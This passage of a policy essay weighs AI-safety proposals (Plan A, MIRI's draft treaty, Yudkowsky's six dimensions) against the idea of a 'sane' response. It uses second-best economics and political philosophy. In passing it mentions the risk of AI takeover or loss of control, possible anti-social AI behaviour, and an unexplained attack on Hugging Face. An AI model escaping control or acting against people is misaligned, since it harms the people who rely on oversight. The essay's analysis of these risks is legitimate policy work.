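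Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, objects to Plan A in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, and Demsetz might have liked his objection. Tabarrok argues that companies will keep paying for alignment because it makes AI products more useful. He would not give large powers to new institutions without an extremely clear view of both the risks and the solutions. Mowshowitz replies that a problem can be important even if nobody will pay to solve it, since markets can neglect harms to outsiders. His reply is close to Arrow's argument, and Demsetz's question about that argument still needs an answer.

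The best reply is that Demsetz objected to the inference that because something falls short of an ideal, it should be replaced with that ideal. Somebody who only diagnoses a shortfall doesn't make that inference. The detailed proposals also compare real alternatives, as Demsetz wanted. MIRI admits what the world would lose under its draft treaty. The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with several rivals and still thinks the plan carries a substantial risk of an AI takeover. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group invites people to write rival scenarios in the same depth, including some for plans that would be worse but easier to carry out. It is considering prizes for useful follow-up work.

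The White House is the one place where Plan A relies on different people. The scenario covers what would happen if China cheated aggressively or regulators approved a flawed safety case, but its main storyline depends on an unusually wise president. A fair comparison would also have to include how Plan A would go under the officials who ran this summer's improvised controls on new models.

But ordinary people can act very differently when their circumstances change. As Mowshowitz points out, hardly anyone in January 2020 expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions in cash. Demsetz's charge also applies to the critics if they compare Plan A with an unregulated world in which nothing goes badly wrong.

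### When a partial step makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of second best. An economy has to meet many conditions at once to reach the best possible outcome. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if it can't meet one of them, meeting more of the others will not necessarily improve the outcome and may make it worse.

Suppose a single company makes a chemical for $20 a tonne, and every tonne does $50 of damage to the neighbours. Buyers would pay about $100 for the first tonne and $1 less for each further one. The best output, once the damage is counted, is 30 tonnes. The company makes 40, because making more would push down its price. Competing companies would make 80. With the monopoly, society is about $400 better off than if nobody made the chemical, but with competition it is about $800 worse off. Ending the monopoly corrects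 a fault and gives buyers a lower price, but it leaves society as a whole worse off unless somebody also deals with the pollution.

The 2022 LessWrong post *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?* makes a similar argument about AI. It discusses policies it calls pro-growth, which are letting in more skilled immigrants, building cheaper and denser housing (especially around San Francisco), and providing cheap nuclear and renewable energy. Many people would expect a saner society to do all of these, but they could also bring AGI sooner by giving AI companies more researchers nearby and cheaper power for their computers.

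If a society gets better at growth before it gets better at handling AI, its improved policies could therefore raise the risk of extinction. As its decisions become more rational, its prospects first fall into a valley, and they recover only once it is rational enough to handle AI too. This implies, awkwardly, that people who worry about AI should perhaps oppose policies they would otherwise support.

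Whether this is right depends on whether growth speeds up AI research or alignment research more. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and alignment needs 25 years of work at the present rate. Then 80% of the alignment work would be done in time. If growth speeds up both kinds of research by a quarter, AGI arrives in 16 years and 80% of the alignment work is still done by then. If growth speeds up AI research by a quarter but alignment research by only a tenth, the share falls to about 70%.

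The post considers several counterarguments. Having more clever people live close together might help safety research enough to make up for faster AI. This seems less likely for cheap energy, which makes big experiments easier, because those probably do more for capabilities than for safety. AGI might come too soon for such policies to matter, or so late that decades of stagnation would do more harm than the delay did good. Stagnation might also bring political collapse. And a civilization sensible enough to get growth right may well get AI right too, in which case the valley is small or doesn't exist. The writer finds these replies "underwhelming" but the conclusion "very distasteful", and asks whether they have missed something.

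One reader answered that every major new technology, including machine guns and nuclear weapons, has had such a valley. The reader didn't think this could help anyone decide what to do, because the people who worry about a technology can't stop the people who build it.

The part about housing and immigration has probably weakened since 2022. Kokotajlo now gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and few new flats would be ready by then. Cheap power still matters, since companies are building data centres now.

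The detailed plans could also make things worse if they were only partly carried out. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project worries that Plan B could turn into sabotage without the slowdown, which would keep all the dangers of the race and add early escalation and more concentrated power. Plan A could leave a large compute overhang if it collapsed. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Kokotajlo accepted that the United States and China might begin Plan A and then switch to a worse, more authoritarian version.

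However, Lipsey and Lancaster showed only that a partial step can do harm, so somebody has to check each one. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks weaker versions of Plan A would still help and could grow into better ones. That seems right for research on verification, which would waste some money if no deal ever came but do little other damage. It seems wrong for vast new data centres in Mongolia and Canada, which make sense only while the deal lasts. A benchmark that lists its parts at least lets people sort them in this way, unlike the bare statement that a sane world would stop racing.

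### Disputed odds and the word "sane"

A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% should want very different policies, and both could be rational. Calling one of those policies "sane" implies that the person who favors the other is irrational, and gives them no reason to change their estimate.

Ngo's view of AI risk is hard to classify as sane or insane. He takes the dangers seriously, but he expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, so that in 10 to 20 years control of AI matters about as much as control of the American or Chinese military does today. One of his reasons is that AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on the world. He compares this to academic psychology, where thousands of clever people who passed difficult exams have not made robust progress in understanding the mind. Kokotajlo replied that AI is already speeding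 up AI research, which is an effect on the world and probably the most important kind. Calling either of them insane would not help settle this disagreement about evidence.

Mowshowitz handles this unevenly. He says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly, and that refusing even to consider the scenario is a "respectable response". But he is much less generous to Ramez Naam, who had said what would change his mind: evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and "plausible anti social volition" in AI systems. Mowshowitz doubted that this answer could be both sincere and self-aware, and predicted that people who ask for such evidence will change their criteria when they get it. His experience may support that prediction. But Naam had named things that people can look for, and the attack on Hugging Face bears on at least one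 of them, so it would be reasonable to ask him whether he has changed his mind.

Contempt can also backfire. After readers complained about the tone of the group's reply to Krier, the group softened it and withdrew two claims, according to Hamamoto.

A benchmark can avoid being insulting by stating its assumptions. Andy Masley, an early reviewer of Plan A whom Mowshowitz quotes, says he has no idea whether AI will progress extremely fast, whether alignment is very hard, or how well AI can replace people in the economy. Yet he found it surprisingly difficult to fault the conclusions the scenario draws from its assumptions about these questions. People can therefore agree that a response is too small for a danger of a given size even if they disagree about how large the danger is.

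Another way to make the comparison fair is to judge people by their own beliefs. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all say that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so we can compare their conduct with what that belief requires without holding them to someone else's estimate of the risk. This doesn't work for Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't share the belief.

It also helps to look for actions worth taking even if the risk is modest. In the corrected version of Jones's model, large spending on safety starts to make sense at a risk of about 2.4%, below the typical estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Justifying a halt lasting decades requires either a much higher risk or a strong concern for future generations.

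### What philosophers say about unreachable ideals

Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether an ideal that nobody will reach is of any use. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls began with what he called ideal theory, which sets out principles for a society where conditions are favourable and nearly everyone obeys just rules. He knew no such society existed and that the urgent questions, such as how to punish crime or when to go to war, arise because people break the rules. But he thought ideal theory gave "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". Reformers with no picture of a just society will struggle to tell which injustices are the worst, or whether a reform is bringing their society closer to justice.

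This supports Alexander's complaint that few people can picture a good outcome from AI. But full compliance is an awkward assumption here, because if every government kept its promises, an AI treaty could be short and would need no inspectors, and most of what makes the problem hard would disappear. Plan A and MIRI's draft are more useful because they assume that some countries will cheat, which makes them largely non-ideal theory in Rawls's terms.

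Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we don't need an ideal to compare options. We can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing that Everest is the tallest, and believing that the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect painting would not help us choose between a Dalí and a Picasso. The option closest to the ideal also isn't always the best one available. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. Sen wanted people to compare the options they have, and to act where those with different values agree. For example, people could agree that slavery should end without agreeing on what a perfect society would look like.

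Lifland's estimates are comparisons of this kind. A reader can accept that Plan C is better than Plan D without deciding whether Plan A is better than a shutdown. Amodei and MIRI disagree about whether anybody should build superintelligence soon, but both would presumably prefer to have outside evaluators working inside AI companies.

In 2010, the philosopher A. John Simmons replied to Sen that the higher of two nearby peaks is not always the better one to climb, because the lower one may lie on the route to the summit. This matters for AI because some steps are hard to undo. Tighter export controls might slow China and look like an improvement each year, while making China less and less willing to agree to anything. People who compared only the next two options would miss this, and some idea of the destination would help them notice it.

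David Estlund has made the strongest defence of standards that nobody will meet, most fully in *Utopophobia* (2020). He separates what people can't do from what they won't do. A professor is extremely unlikely to dance like a chicken during a lecture, but is able to. If a man says he can't bring himself to stop dumping rubbish by the roadside, we don't conclude that he is allowed to carry on. Similarly, the 3–15% odds of Plan A count against betting on it, but don't show that governments would be right to reject it.

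A separate question is what somebody should do when others, or their own future self, will fall short. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter illustrated it in 1986 with Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a certain book. Ideally the professor would accept the invitation and write the review. But after accepting, the professor would keep putting it off until it was too late, so it seems better to decline. An American president might be in a similar position. Signing a deal and keeping it could be best, but if a successor is sure to abandon it after the world has built far more computing power, it may be better not to sign that particular deal.

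Another of Estlund's examples is even closer to the AI race. A patient needs one surgeon, Slice, to operate and another, Patch, to stitch the wound. Slice shouldn't cut if Patch won't be there, and Patch has nothing to stitch if Slice stays away. Both go golfing, as each would have done whatever the other did, and the patient dies. Something has gone badly wrong, but it is hard to say which surgeon broke a duty, given what the other was going to do.

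AI developers describe themselves in similar terms. Hassabis thought he would support a pause if the others did, and a pause by one company might achieve little. But just as the surgeons could have phoned each other, a developer that would join a collective pause can say so publicly, state its terms and ask its rivals to respond. It would lose little by doing so. Since September, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have started to do something like this for limits on the pace of AI, though not for a pause.

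Kokotajlo defends Plan A on similar grounds. He told Axios, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that it is still good to "recommend what would actually be good" even when the audience probably won't listen. Someone replying under *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that the plan "probably won't happen" but still favours pitching it to the Trump administration.

A doctor is right to tell a smoker to quit even if the smoker won't, but a good doctor also advises patients who keep smoking. The AI Futures Project has begun to offer this second kind of advice. One of its ideas from August, as Hamamoto describes it, would make companies reserve perhaps 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work done in the open. In September it asked policymakers, in a one-page summary, for more modest steps, such as tracking chips, hiring more AI experts into government and funding verification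 research.

### Four tests of a fair benchmark

A fair benchmark consists of specific actions, such as "inspect every cluster above 16 H100s", because people can work out what an action would cost and what problems it might cause. They can't do that with a general instruction like "take the risk seriously".

People who compare our world with a sane one should also publish their standard before the events they judge by it. After an accident or a foolish remark, a critic can easily say that a sane world would have acted differently, and can always ask for slightly more than what happened. Publishing early also lets others check the critics. In February the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. Hamamoto reports that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. *AI 2027* had predicted a gap of three to nine months between leading developers,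 but the actual gap was zero to two months. That error matters because Plan C relies on a leading company having a lead it can use up.

The benchmark should be usable by people who reasonably disagree about how large the risk is. Any action it includes should be worth taking across a wide range of risk estimates, or its proponents should say how high the risk must be to justify it.

Finally, it should say which actor could do what. "Humanity" can't sign a treaty or secure a data centre.

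| Benchmark | Names actions | Published in advance | Survives disagreement about the risk | Says who could do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare "sane world" remark | Rarely | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| A halt, as in MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, with numerical limits | Yes, in 2025 | Partly, but weak at low odds | Yes, mainly the United States and China |
| Plan A | Yes, in great detail | Yes, with later revisions | Some parts do | Yes for the United States, much less for smaller countries |
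| Yudkowsky's six dimensions | Yes for security, less so for mindset | Yes, written in 2017 | Security does, most of the rest does not | Yes, the project's leaders and board |

Yudkowsky's bare remark about Nadella fails nearly every test. It came after the boast, depends on Yudkowsky's view of the danger, and doesn't say what Nadella should have done apart from talking differently. It works as a diagnosis only for people who already agree, and it gives nobody a goal to work toward. Dai's remark is better because it identifies missing work that people might want done even if they don't expect human extinction. But it doesn't say whose job the work is, so nobody can use it to assign blame.

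For anyone who puts the risk at 10% or more and thinks a halt would remove much of it, MIRI's draft treaty clearly shows what the current response lacks. It is a less secure target, because the halt might not last. Blame is hard to assign because the two governments could only halt together. It would be unfair to blame one for lacking a treaty that the other had refused, but neither seems to have proposed one.

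Plan A is the best target of the four, because it includes a comparison with alternatives and now comes with first steps. Anyone who uses it as a diagnosis has to separate the deal from the story around it. It would be harsh to blame a president for not achieving the whole plan, which needs China's consent and several years of excellent judgment. It is much fairer to criticise a government that doesn't fund verification research or find out where the chips in its own territory are, since it could do both without anyone's agreement. The plan is less helpful to other countries. Hamamoto found only one mention of Japan in its 90 pages, in a list of middle powers under Plan C.

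Yudkowsky wrote the six dimensions in 2017, long before today's leading models, so nobody can accuse him of tailoring them to embarrass the companies that now build AI. The security levels are clear, and any company with valuable secrets would want to reach most of them whatever it thought about extinction. Alignment mindset is a poor basis for blame as long as only a few people can judge who has it. The requirement for a two-year lead is a worse one, because at most one developer can be two years ahead of all the others, and the rest must fall short however careful they are. If every developer aimed for that lead, they would race each other.

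It is fairest to blame a developer for failures that it could easily have avoided on its own. For example, Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills on systems that it wrongly believed had no internet connection. It could have checked the connection without a treaty, a lead over its rivals or any particular view about superintelligence.
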